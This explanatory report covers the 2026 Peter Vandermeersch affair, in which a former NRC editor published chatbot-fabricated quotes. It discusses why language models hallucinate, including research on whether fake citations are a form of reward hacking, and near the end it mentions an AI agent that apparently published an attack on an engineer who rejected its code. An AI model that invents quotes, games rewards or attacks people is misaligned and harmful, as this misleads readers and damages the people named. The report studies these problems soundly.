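# The Peter Vandermeersch affair: AI-fabricated quotes and newsroom verification

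## What did Peter Vandermeersch publish, and how were the false quotes found?

In March 2026, the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that its former editor-in-chief, Peter Vandermeersch, had published dozens of quotes that did not appear in the sources he cited. Vandermeersch was by then a fellow at Mediahuis, the Belgian publishing group that owns NRC, and wrote a newsletter about the state of journalism, including how AI affects it. On the day NRC's article appeared, he admitted that he had relied on chatbot summaries without checking them, and Mediahuis announced his suspension from the fellowship.

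The chatbots run on large language models, AI systems that developers train to continue text. These models can hallucinate, which means they produce statements that read as fact but have no basis in their source or in the world. A fabricated quote here means words in quotation marks attributed to a person who did not say them. This definition leaves out the writer's intent because Vandermeersch says he trusted the summaries when he wrote from them.

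### His career and his advice on AI

Vandermeersch was 65 when the story broke. He had been a foreign correspondent in Paris and New York, then editor-in-chief of De Standaard in Brussels from 1999 to 2010 and of NRC Handelsblad in Amsterdam from 2010 to 2019, according to the columnist Fintan O'Toole in The Irish Times' *Once one of the most influential people in Irish media* (2026). In 2019, the year Mediahuis took control of the company that publishes the Irish Independent, he moved to Ireland as its publisher. He was chief executive there from 2022 to 2025, according to Arthur Beesley in The Irish Times' *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material*.

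He left that job in October 2025 to become the group's first "Journalism and Society" fellow. When Mediahuis announced the appointment that August, he said his subjects would include trust, polarisation, press freedom, local journalism and the responsible use of AI in newsrooms. Much of his work as a fellow went into a Substack newsletter with Dutch and English versions. Some posts also ran as articles in Mediahuis newspapers, so errors in them could reach people who didn't read the newsletter.

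Vandermeersch supported the use of AI in journalism in his essay *Journalism is at a crossroads* (December 2025). According to his note beneath it, WAN-IFRA (the World Association of News Publishers) had published the essay and NRC had carried it in Dutch. He argued that AI should take over slow, repetitive jobs such as sorting documents, transcribing interviews, comparing sources and "summarising dense reports". Reporters could then spend more time on work he thought only people can do, such as cultivating sources and confronting the powerful. He considered many journalists' fears for their jobs and the quality of their work understandable but misdirected. He saw a greater danger outside newsrooms, in a flood of synthetic material that looks like news and that no journalist has examined. He therefore recommended openness about method, arguing that in a time of deepfakes and fabricated quotes,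 journalism had to show "not only what it reports but how it knows".

This advice is incomplete. A reporter who lets a chatbot summarise a report still has to check the report before printing anything from it, but Vandermeersch never warned in the essay that the summary might be wrong.

Elsewhere he insisted on verification, which means checking a statement against its original source, or with the person quoted, before publication. In posts that O'Toole quotes, Vandermeersch urged newsrooms to invest in "time, verification and scepticism" and to let young people see how journalists check their stories. He had also written about British newspapers that quoted nonexistent experts on energy prices and home renovation.

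### The NRC investigation

Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, started with a single text by Vandermeersch about "Journalism 2050", a December 2025 special issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR), an American magazine about the press. According to CJR's *Future Forecasting* (2025), the issue grew out of a conversation between its editors and colleagues at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism about what the news would feel like in 2050. Van den Bos suspected that Vandermeersch's text contained inaccuracies generated by AI, and in early March 2026 he contacted CJR and the Tow Center.

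In CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026), Columbia professor Emily Bell writes that Vandermeersch quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists and credited the quotes to the special issue. By her account, none of the eight appeared there as he had quoted them, and van den Bos could not find the words anywhere else. Bell, who was one of the eight, co-hosts the project's podcast but had not said the words on it or, as far as she can tell, anywhere else.

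As a starting point this was unusually easy to test, since a special issue is a finite set of pieces and its editors know who is in it. The rest of the newsletter took more work. Van den Bos's reporting moved on to Vandermeersch's other posts, where the stated sources included news articles and scientific studies, and the basic check was to look for each suspect quote in the publication that was supposed to contain it. NRC also asked people whether they had said the words, in that publication or anywhere else. The last step before publication was to confront the writer. Vandermeersch confirms, in Vandermeersch's *I am admitting my mistake* (2026), that the journalist brought the quotes to him first. (He calls the journalist an NRC staff member; Bell calls van den Bos a freelancer.)

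NRC published its findings on Thursday 19 March. Of the 53 posts, 15 (28%) contained quotes that did not appear in the sources Vandermeersch cited, with dozens of such quotes in all. Seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had not made the statements in the publications he named or, as far as they could remember, anywhere else.

A quote that is missing from its stated source may still be genuine, because the writer may have cited the wrong article. A denial from the speaker removes most of that doubt, though memory is fallible, as the seven acknowledged. NRC's firmest finding is therefore that the quotes attributed to these seven people were false, while "dozens" is the number it could not trace. News reports tended not to distinguish untraced quotes from false ones. DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026), for instance, describes all 15 pieces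 as containing fake quotes. But NRC itself used the word "fictitious", and Vandermeersch defended none of the quotes and wrote of the journalist that "he is right", so it would be surprising if many of the untraced quotes turned out to be real.

NRC's findings, which Beesley quotes at length in English, give a single total for two weblogs, one in Dutch and one in English. It is unclear from that passage whether an essay published in both languages was counted once or twice. If such essays were counted twice, the 15 posts could be as few as eight distinct essays. The share would probably stay near 28%, since a translation normally has the same quotes as its original, but he would have failed to check a source on fewer occasions.

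Neither check can show where a quote came from. People invented quotes long before chatbots existed, and Bell allows for this when she says the posts contained quotes that were "AI-generated, or otherwise fabricated". The evidence that chatbots were involved comes mainly from Vandermeersch himself.

### The apology

He gave that evidence the same day, in a post on the newsletter. He wrote that he had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and "Google Notebook" while writing in the last quarter of 2025. The Irish Examiner's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist over AI-generated quotes in newsletter* identifies the last of these as NotebookLM, a Google tool for questioning and summarising documents that the user supplies. He had been enthusiastic about the tools and wanted to experiment with them. He had them summarise reports and wrote from the summaries, trusting them to be accurate. That was how, despite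 his years of experience, he "fell into the trap of hallucinations".

Vandermeersch's post is less clear about how a summary became a quote. He wrote that he had wrongly put words into people's mouths and should have presented them as paraphrases, and that some of the quotes reflected his interpretation of what people had said. But he also wrote that language models are so good that they produce "irresistible quotes", which an author is then tempted to use. Putting quotation marks around a chatbot's summary is a different error from copying text that the chatbot has already put in quotation marks. The Irish Times' *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (2026) says that a writer who turns indirect speech into direct speech has broken a second rule, in addition to failing to verify. Vandermeersch declined to comment further for that article.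 In his post, he did not make clear how many quotes arose in each way, and he did not mention whether AI wrote any of the articles themselves.

Vandermeersch wrote that he had consistently argued for human oversight, the rule that a person checks AI output and answers for it before publication, but that it "fell short" in his own work. He still used AI tools for translation, for working through documents and for trying out ideas, headlines and angles, but trusted them much less than before. Working through documents is similar to the use that had gone wrong, and he did not explain what he now did differently to check the results.

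### The months without a correction

Vandermeersch acknowledged a second mistake in the post, which is harder to blame on the software. He had realised "a few months ago" that some of the quotes were incorrect. He became less enthusiastic about AI and used it less, but he did not correct the errors before NRC exposed them.

It is uncertain how long Vandermeersch knew about the problem. Desmarais (2026) reports in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* that Vandermeersch first discovered it in 2025, when two of his articles turned out to contain AI-generated quotes. The English text of the apology gives neither the year nor the number of articles, although "a few months" before March 2026 would fit with 2025.

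The date matters because the investigation began with Vandermeersch's post about CJR's special issue. CJR introduced that issue on 8 December 2025, so he can hardly have written the post earlier. If Desmarais has the year right, Vandermeersch either learned of the problem within about three weeks of the issue's appearance or published the post already knowing that chatbots had given him false quotes. This is an inference from loose dates, and nobody has shown which it was. The dates also don't quite fit his apology, in which he places his careless use of AI in the last quarter of 2025 and the newsletter's "early months". Press.pl's *Sztuczna, kusząca, niebezpieczna. Fascynacja AI pogrążyła byłego naczelnego dziennika w Holandii*, a Polish feature by Łukasz Koterba, puts the unverifiable quotes in texts from the turn of 2025 and 2026.

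The delay affected Irish newspapers as well as his own newsletter, because their editors had printed some of this material and their readers went without a warning in the meantime. Those editors had reported to him as chief executive until the previous autumn. As The Irish Times observed, he had a clear duty to tell them once he knew, and he has not explained why he did not.

### The suspension and the removal of articles

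Mediahuis responded on the evening of 19 March with a statement from its group chief executive, Gert Ysebaert, quoted in The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*. "This should never have happened," he said. Ysebaert said that the group had strict AI rules, which treated diligence, human oversight and transparency as essential, and that Vandermeersch had not followed them. The company was in discussion with Vandermeersch and had "decided to temporarily suspend him from his role as Fellow".

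Vandermeersch described the same decision differently, writing that he had decided "together with Mediahuis" to suspend his activities for a time. The Brussels Times' *Former De Standaard editor-in-chief suspended for using AI quotes* (2026) reports that he made the decision himself after talks with the company, which then confirmed it. The accounts differ on whether this was a penalty or a voluntary withdrawal. Ysebaert's wording is better evidence of who had the authority, because "we have decided to suspend him" describes the employer's own act. The Dutch version of the statement, which appears in GeenStijl's mocking blog post from the same evening, *LOL. NRC betrapt "eigen" Peter Vandermeersch*, has the same construction. Vandermeersch may well have agreed to the suspension, in which case both descriptions are true but incomplete.

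Beesley reports that the Irish Independent removed eight of Vandermeersch's articles from its website and app. According to Briefly's *Mediahuis suspends former Irish boss Peter Vandermeersch*, a digest of the Irish Independent's own coverage, the paper said it had removed a number of his articles "while we clarify matters". The Sunday Independent and the Belfast Telegraph also removed pieces. Because the Irish Independent acted before it had finished checking, the removals don't prove that all eight articles contained fabrications. Removing an article keeps new readers from seeing a false quote, but it doesn't tell someone who read the article in January which quotes were false.

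NRC had itself run Vandermeersch's December essay on its opinion pages three months before exposing him, as GeenStijl pointed out. The digest in Briefly also lists NRC articles among those in which the investigation found problems, without identifying them.

Mediahuis called the suspension temporary but gave no end date, and told The Brussels Times only that it would look at how to prevent such cases. As of early December 2026, neither the company nor Vandermeersch appears to have announced an outcome, and he appears to have made no further public statement about the quotes. Press.pl returned to the story on 5 December and presented his case as a warning to people fascinated by AI, in journalism and outside it.

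## How can a chatbot summary produce a quote that nobody said?

Vandermeersch traced his false quotes to chatbot summaries. A summary can contain errors even though the facts are already in the document, because a chatbot generates new text rather than picking out sentences. The language model behind it takes in the document and the request as one long text and continues that text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it calculates how probable every possible next token is, the software picks one of the more likely ones, and the cycle repeats with that token added. The document strongly influences these probabilities, so most of a summary usually agrees with it. But the basic process has no step that compares the finished summary with the source.

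A chatbot produces quotation marks the same way it produces words, by predicting likely next tokens. Writing about journalism is full of quotes, so an opening quotation mark is often likely after a speaker's name, and the likely words after it are ones that suit the speaker and the subject. Those may be the speaker's actual words, since models can copy long passages exactly. They may also be a tidier version or something new. Readers take quotation marks to mean that somebody copied the words, but a model's output contains them only because they were probable at that point.

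*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, has an example of both errors in a single answer. The BBC asked Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, why refuse collectors in Birmingham were on strike. In the BBC article that Perplexity cited, the union leader Sharon Graham had spoken of "savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000 "with no mitigation". Perplexity changed this to "drastic pay reductions" of up to £8,000 "without any compensation", which is a paraphrase with roughly the same meaning, presented in quotation marks. Two more quotes, which the answer credited to the union and the city council, were not in the cited articles, and the BBC could not find them elsewhere.

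### Why training encourages a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, looks at two stages of training to explain why a model often fills a gap when it has no reliable information.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can learn spelling from enough examples because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a person's birthday or the exact wording of a remark that someone made once on a podcast. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model whose probabilities match its training text will make errors on such facts even if the text contains no mistakes. The proof compares writing with a simpler task, sorting valid statements from invalid ones. Under their assumptions, the model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in sorting, and the model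 sorts poorly when there is no pattern to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Later training is supposed to correct this. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring undermines this correction, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, more than the zero for "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests they examined used right-or-wrong grading. Developers use such scores to choose and tune models, so a model that guesses when uncertain can outrank one that admits it doesn't know. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and penalising errors to match. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points,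 so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), published in *Nature*, tested a version of this remedy. Four leading models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) each answered 4,326 factual questions. A simple safeguard, in which the model answered twice and abstained if the answers disagreed, reduced both errors and correct answers, so it would look like a step backwards in an ordinary ranking. When the questions stated a scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores. Without the safeguard, all four models scored worse under heavy penalties than a model that always declined to answer.

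Other experiments support parts of this account. In *KARL* (2026), a right-or-wrong reward during training stopped models from declining to answer and led to high hallucination rates. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten small models and found signals that a question had no answer, yet the models still leaned towards answering about 27% of such questions. Some of the questions came with a passage that lacked the answer, which is similar to asking a chatbot for a good quote from a report that has none.

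The most direct test of whether the reward causes fake sources gave a mixed result. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to openly downloadable models at different stages of training. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in models that had been through the later stages, but not in the three that had only been pretrained. The two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. Naboulsi also predicted that later training would increase fabrication most on the questions that most invited it, but it didn't. The paper's conclusion is "possibly, but not proven", because a model that was simply following the instruction to supply sources would behave in much the same way. Either explanation should worry a journalist who asks a chatbot for striking quotes, although the experiment tested only citations.

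### Memory, search and uploaded documents

Vandermeersch named ChatGPT, Perplexity and NotebookLM. ChatGPT can answer without consulting a document, using only patterns learned in training. The reliability of such answers depends heavily on the model. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often models without web search produced accurate references, and the rates ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%.

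Perplexity searches the web and passes what it finds to a model, and ChatGPT can do the same. This gives the model text to copy from, but the search may return the wrong page, and the model may misreport the right one. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, a Tow Center study, tested eight such tools in February 2025. It gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search returned the source of every excerpt within its first three results. The AI tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Perplexity's error rate was 37% and Grok 3's was 94%. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles and signalled doubt in only 15 of its 200 answers. The study ran each query once, and some publishers had blocked the tools from reading their sites, though a tool that can't read an article can still say so. Because the test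 used real excerpts and asked for their sources, it measured false attribution, not invented quotes.

The EBU and BBC study did check quotes. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Of 2,709 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, most often with sourcing. The journalists found significant errors in the quotes in 12% of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, with rates from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. One bad quote among several was enough to count against an answer, so the share of individual quotes that were wrong was probably lower. Some quotes were worded correctly but attributed to the wrong person. ChatGPT, for instance, credited President Zelensky with a remark by one of his ministers, even though the article it cited named the right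 speaker.

NotebookLM links its statements to passages in the uploaded documents. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared it with ChatGPT and Gemini on a task like a reporter's, using up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok in the United States. The test took place in July and August 2025, shortly before Vandermeersch started his newsletter, so the tools must have been close to the ones he used. Hallucinations appeared in 40% of ChatGPT's answers, 40% of Gemini's and 13% of NotebookLM's. The tools rarely got names or numbers wrong. More often, they described a document in ways the text didn't support or presented a senator's opinion as fact. Several hallucinations contained fabricated quotations. The percentages are rough because one person marked only 40 answers (NotebookLM's 13% is two out of 15), but they show that uploading the source reduces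 the risk without removing it.

### What has improved since late 2025

Models have improved most clearly at exact copying. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen models sections of medical guidelines and 222 questions, and told them to support every claim with a passage copied word for word. A program then looked for each quote in the section the model cited, allowing for ellipses and small formatting differences. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1-mini, two smaller models already available in 2025, scored 69% and 66.2%.

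Yet GPT-5-mini, also a 2025 model, scored 99.1%. Some models available when Vandermeersch was writing could therefore copy accurately when explicitly instructed to, but an ordinary request for a summary doesn't include that instruction. The test was also favourable because the researchers had GPT-4o-mini generate the questions from the guidelines, so the answers should have been there to quote.

An exact quote can still mislead if it doesn't fully support the claim it accompanies. Quotes fully supported only 37.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims, against 75.6% of GPT-5.4's. Usually the quote supported only part of the claim, and the model had added a detail. Most of those details were elsewhere in the guidelines, and when Zhang and colleagues had another model search for the missing evidence, the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. A reporter who checks only that the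 quoted words exist would miss this kind of error.

Asking a second chatbot to check the quotes is not reliable either. In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), GPT-5 approved some legal citations even though the quoted words were not on the cited page. Searching the page in a browser would have caught these errors.

In the BBC's part of the EBU study, the share of answers about news with significant problems fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, before Vandermeersch's newsletter began, although the second round used free versions and the first had mostly used paid ones. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard later gave six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on propaganda, a test Abu-Fadel (2026) describes in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. The chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search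 engines, according to Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, while the AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. This test measured how well the tools rejected false stories, not how accurately they reproduced quotes, so it can't be used to update the EBU's 12% figure. Emily Bell, writing in CJR in March 2026, thought the citation problem that the Tow Center had found was not improving, but she gave no new figures.

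### The quote attributed to Emily Bell

In his post about CJR's special issue, Vandermeersch quoted Bell as saying that "the next frontier of journalism is not immersive technology, but immersive understanding". When NRC asked whether she had said it, she answered that she certainly hoped not, because it "makes me sound like an idiot", as The Irish Times reports. (Bell's own article has "immersive knowledge"; translation between Dutch and English may explain the difference.)

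A chatbot may have produced the whole sentence as direct speech. If Vandermeersch asked what the contributors thought about the future of news, the answer would probably have named Bell, because of her connection with the project, and followed her name with a neat contrast about a "next frontier". If the chatbot was answering from its training alone, it had no text to copy, because the issue came out in December 2025, too late to be in the training data of the models then available. With search or an uploaded copy, it had the real text, but the 2025 tests found that chatbots sometimes invented material even then.

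The other possibility is that the chatbot wrote, without quotation marks, that Bell saw understanding rather than technology as journalism's next frontier. In that case, Vandermeersch turned this into a direct quote himself.

The Irish Times called the difference "not a minor distinction", because adding the quotation marks would be a second fault besides the failure to verify. It also matters for prevention, because better models should make invented quotes rarer but can't stop a writer from putting quotation marks around a summary, even an accurate one.

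Bell rejects Vandermeersch's statement that he should have presented the words as paraphrases. A paraphrase needs an original, and she could not find one. Google's AI summary led her to a speech in which someone else had quoted her on another subject. She is right that removing the quotation marks would not have fixed the passage, because it would still have attributed to her an opinion she had not expressed. But her objection doesn't rule out the second possibility, that the chatbot invented the opinion in indirect speech and Vandermeersch then turned it into a direct quote. In that case, both contributed to the false quote.

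The wording alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The Irish Times thought the sentence sounded like typical AI output, but conceded that media executives talked like this long before chatbots. The chat history or an early draft might settle the question, but Vandermeersch has published neither, and he hasn't said which tool he used for this post. Parts of his apology support each explanation, and the answer may differ from quote to quote.

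## What did critics conclude, and where did they disagree?

The critics agreed that Vandermeersch should have checked the quotes, regardless of how the false ones arose. They disagreed about whether other journalists should stop using the same tools and about how far the blame extended beyond him.

The fullest arguments came from Emily Bell in the United States and from two articles in The Irish Times, a competitor of the Mediahuis papers that Vandermeersch used to run. The two Irish articles contradict each other on the main question, so neither can represent Irish opinion. In the Netherlands, a hostile blog and the editor of a university newspaper commented, but no comment from NRC's ombudsman, the trade magazine Villamedia or the daily de Volkskrant has been found. Criticism is also hard to find from academic ethicists, Ireland's National Union of Journalists and Flanders, where Vandermeersch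 edited De Standaard for over a decade.

### Should journalists use these tools at all?

Fintan O'Toole's advice on generating articles with AI, in his column for The Irish Times, was "don't do it". He compared a journalist who does so to a chef who serves a reheated supermarket ready meal. He argued that such an article is phoney even if it is entirely accurate, because the journalist doesn't really know whether it is true. Making AI more accurate would therefore not answer his objection. O'Toole thinks that journalists rely on verification and scepticism, and that machines are incapable of either.

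The argument works well against an article that a chatbot wrote and nobody checked. It is weaker against a reporter who uses AI to find a passage in a long report and then reads the passage, because that reporter knows what the report says. Many newsroom uses are even further from a chatbot-written article. Dublin Inquirer's *AI is not just coming to newsrooms in Ireland, it’s already here* lists transcribing interviews, searching large collections of documents and suggesting headlines. One journalist at The Journal has been using the chatbot Claude to help translate his own articles from Irish into English, and he is well placed to notice mistakes because he wrote the originals.

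The other article in The Irish Times, a media analysis of 23 March 2026, rejected a "cordon sanitaire" between journalism and AI as unrealistic and probably undesirable, because it would cut journalists off from a technology that is transforming communication. That is a good reason for journalists to understand AI, but they can do so without using it in their work.

The claim that separation is unrealistic has better support. AI Report, a news platform founded by the Dutch technology journalist Alexander Klöpping, examined 252 opinion pieces from five national newspapers, including NRC. According to Nieuws.nl's *Onderzoek* (2026), it judged that AI had written 49 of them entirely and another 57 in part, and the editors reacted with surprise and criticism. The count may contain errors, since AI Report apparently used AI to detect the AI text. But if it is roughly right, a newspaper that bans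 AI tools for its own staff will still print AI text unless it also checks outside submissions.

Vandermeersch is closer to the media analysis than to O'Toole. In *I am admitting my mistake*, he remained convinced that AI could help journalism "become better, dig deeper, and be more precise", though not in the way he had used it. His conduct makes this view harder to defend. He knew about hallucinations, had warned colleagues about them and believed in human oversight, yet he didn't check. A summary saves time because the writer no longer has to read the document, but the writer would have noticed the error by reading it. Still, one case doesn't show how often this happens, because reporters who check their summaries don't attract news coverage.

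Two journalists who commented on the case described their own checks. In *Made-up stuff*, Degens (2026), editor-in-chief of Maastricht University's newspaper Observant, recalls asking Google why a bishop had stepped down. The AI overview gave her vague phrases such as "ongoing conflict". She clicked through to the newspapers it cited and, after half an hour, found that the story was much more complex. Her newsroom has no strict AI rules yet because it uses ChatGPT and Copilot only occasionally, to translate a few sentences or suggest headlines, which she finds mostly clichéd. ChatGPT could not summarise an impenetrable memorandum she gave it, though she admits that she and her colleagues are amateurs at writing prompts.

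Łukasz Koterba, writing for Press.pl in Poland, uses the tools more. He admitted at the start of his feature on Vandermeersch that he had brainstormed with Claude and ChatGPT, asked them to help find statements and documents, and consulted AI about the language of some emails. He checked everything at the source, transcribed his interviews himself and typed every sentence of the article. Both journalists treat AI output as a lead to follow up, which avoids O'Toole's objection, but the checking takes up some of the time that the tools save.

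Readers may object even to careful use of AI by journalists. Goutier (2026) wrote in the headline of *Ons publiek gebruikt steeds meer AI*, a Villamedia column on AI news, that the audience uses AI more and more but doesn't think journalists should.

### Is AI becoming more accurate?

O'Toole's second argument does depend on error rates. He wrote that AI "is not getting more accurate", only better at making false quotes and facts look plausible.

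The measurements contradict the first part of that claim. The BBC found fewer problems when it repeated its test of chatbots' answers about the news, and the best recent models can copy quotes exactly when told to.

The second part is harder to dismiss because even a model that copies exactly may attach a genuine quote to a claim that the quote only partly supports. Readers are less likely to notice this than a garbled quote.

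Bell, writing in CJR, saw no improvement in chatbots' citations and added that the problem was infecting journalism and academic work on an "increasingly alarming scale". She could be right about the scale even as the models improve, because the number of false quotes in circulation depends on how many people use chatbots as well as how often chatbots err.

### Who is responsible?

Bell's article includes the line "there's little accountability in blaming a chatbot". She thought Vandermeersch's mea culpa could have been "a bit more culpa, and a lot more mea". This is a little hard on him, since he did admit fault, but his talk of a "trap" and of "irresistible" quotes makes him sound partly like the software's victim. A chatbot can't publish a correction or lose its job, so when a writer shifts part of the blame to it, nobody is held accountable for that part.

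Bell was also one of the people misquoted. She describes a constant low-level anxiety among journalists of her generation that an aside at a panel will turn up in countless AI biographies as the essence of their beliefs. She concedes that journalists misattributed opinions long before AI, but says the person concerned used to have some chance of holding the writer to account. She considers that chance "largely illusory" now. O'Toole also says that false quotes attributed to real people harm both public debate and the person named.

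Her own case is a partial exception, because Menno van den Bos traced the words to a named writer, who admitted the error and stepped back from his post. That took a reporter's investigation, which most people misquoted by a chatbot will never get.

The media analysis in The Irish Times concentrated on what Vandermeersch did after he knew the quotes were false, above all his failure to warn the Irish editors, his former subordinates, that they had printed some of them. This is the strongest charge against him, because a chatbot's hallucination can explain why he believed a quote when he wrote it, but not why he left it in print once he knew it was false. The editors may have printed the quotes partly because they were reluctant to fact-check their former boss, but this is speculation, as nobody has reported how they handled his copy.

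The analysis was less critical of Mediahuis, calling its AI guidelines "a model of clarity". If the rules were clear, the fault lies mainly with the person who broke them. But the analysis also presumed that Vandermeersch managed the newsletter himself. If so, the person meant to check the AI's output was the same enthusiastic writer who was relying on it, and clear rules do little good if nobody else reads the text before publication.

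The Dutch blog GeenStijl thought Mediahuis had been far too lenient with Vandermeersch. It called his position untenable and likened his conduct to that of a young NRC correspondent who, by its account, had made up stories and been "simply thrown out". The comparison raises a fair question about whether senior people get gentler treatment, but it equates two different kinds of conduct. Inventing a story requires intent, whereas Vandermeersch says he believed the summaries, and NRC's findings don't disprove this. GeenStijl also called him a liar, which goes beyond the evidence about how he wrote the posts. The blog is not a neutral judge of Mediahuis, which it says found it too sordid.

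Vandermeersch's suspension was at least public, whereas the Belgian newspaper Le Soir parted quietly with a journalist in November 2026 over unauthorised use of AI in reportedly dozens of articles (van den Broeck, 2026, *Le Soir betrapt journalist op ongeoorloofd gebruik van AI*).

Bell spread the blame more widely than the other critics. She wrote that the central problem was publishers' haste to believe technology companies that offer to "help" journalism. In nearly every example she could think of, the companies had done the opposite. She argued that their highly paid executives lectured newsrooms about trust while the companies tried to use the authority of reporting without paying for it. She cited the journalist Julia Angwin, who was bringing a class action against the writing-software company Grammarly. Angwin accuses Grammarly of using her name and those of dozens of other journalists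 to suggest to customers that the journalists were lending it their editing skills.

This is a serious criticism of the industry, but it fits Vandermeersch less well. By his own account, he took up the chatbots out of personal enthusiasm, and there is no sign that a deal between Mediahuis and a technology company led him to them. He trusted the companies' products to summarise journalists' work, but he had also made part of Bell's argument himself. In a passage that O'Toole quotes, he warned that a society which lets its news be "mined and regurgitated without remuneration" starves itself of truth.

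### Was cost-cutting behind it?

O'Toole asked what could have come over a man whose colleagues thought so highly of him. "I suspect the answer lies in his life as a newspaper business executive," he wrote. Vandermeersch had described part of his fellowship as exploring the "responsible use of AI in newsrooms". O'Toole took this to mean looking for ways to cut more jobs and raise profits. Bell quoted this passage with approval, but O'Toole had offered it as a suspicion, and neither produced a document or a witness to support it.

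Some indirect evidence about the company comes from current and former employees of Mediahuis Ireland, who told The Irish Times that it was reluctant to invest in original reporting under Vandermeersch and preferred to spend on other things, particularly podcasts. The newspaper didn't name them or give any figures. It added that journalists who already expected executives to replace staff with AI would feel that the affair had proved them right, but this describes their mood and is not a finding about Mediahuis.

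Mediahuis was interested in automation. In February 2026, a month before NRC's article, its head of AI strategy, Ana Jakimovska, presented an experiment with AI agents, programs that carry out a series of tasks with little supervision, at an event in London. *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting*, Tobitt's article in the British trade magazine Press Gazette, describes the plan. The company was building a large database of sources such as parliaments, news agencies, think tanks and politicians' social media accounts. Commissioning agents configured for each newspaper choose stories from the database that suit the paper's audience and have "public value". A writing agent drafts the story, another finds pictures, and others check for legal problems and factual errors. A monitoring agent follows public discussion of the story and, if opinion becomes sharply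 divided, sends an editor an outline for a possible opinion piece. Finally, a person reviews and publishes the story.

Jakimovska said she wanted to free the group's 2,000 journalists for "signature journalism", by which she meant interviewing people, knocking on doors and knowing the communities the papers serve. She had expected a backlash from the editors-in-chief but found them supportive, and she called the early results "very encouraging". Vandermeersch had made the same case for AI in his December essay.

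The experiment is consistent with both her reason and O'Toole's suspicion. If software writes the routine news, a publisher can send its reporters out to knock on doors or employ fewer of them, and the plan doesn't commit Mediahuis to the first. Staff numbers over the following years would be better evidence than anyone's statement of motive. O'Toole's worry is common in the trade. Helt (2026), in *Ilyaz Nasrullah over AI in de journalistiek*, interviewed a Dutch critic of the AI industry who asks whether the technology makes journalists' work more enjoyable or mainly cheaper. In Flanders, journalist.be's *De impact van generatieve AI op het journalistieke beroep* (2025), a report by the journalists' union VVJ, has a chapter on the groups at risk, which include sub-editors, freelancers and beginners. Editing is one of the tasks Mediahuis gave to its agents.

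The affair does bear on the experiment in another way, because Mediahuis relies on a person to catch what the agents miss, and in Vandermeersch's case the person failed. An invented quote in a fluent story looks like any other quote, so a reviewer who reads only the finished text will probably miss it. How well the plan works therefore depends on whether reviewers have time to check the sources, which Jakimovska's reported remarks don't cover.

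None of this explains why Vandermeersch left his own quotes unchecked. He had given up the chief executive's job before the newsletter's troubles began, nothing links him to the agent trial, and carelessness with quotes in a newsletter doesn't reduce the wage bill. His workload is at least as plausible an explanation. NRC counted 53 posts in under six months, which is about two a week, or one if it counted the Dutch and English versions separately. Anyone who has to get through reports at that rate has a reason to let a chatbot read them, including a reporter with no interest in the company's profits. This is also conjecture, but it is consistent with what he says he did.

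## How does the case compare with others, and which rules would have caught it?

In the closest parallels to the Vandermeersch affair, experienced reporters at respected publications also attributed AI-fabricated quotes to real people. This happened at Ars Technica, an American technology news site, about a month before NRC's article appeared, and at The New York Times about a month after.

### False quotes from real people

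On 13 February 2026, Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected an AI agent's code. The agent had then apparently published an attack on him. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the quotes in the article, according to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*. Two days after publication, the site replaced the article with *Editor’s Note* (2026), in which editor-in-chief Ken Fisher apologised and wrote that direct quotes "must always reflect what a source actually said". The site later dismissed Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter and a co-author of the article. In TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, Edwards acknowledges the irony of an AI reporter "being tripped up by AI hallucination".

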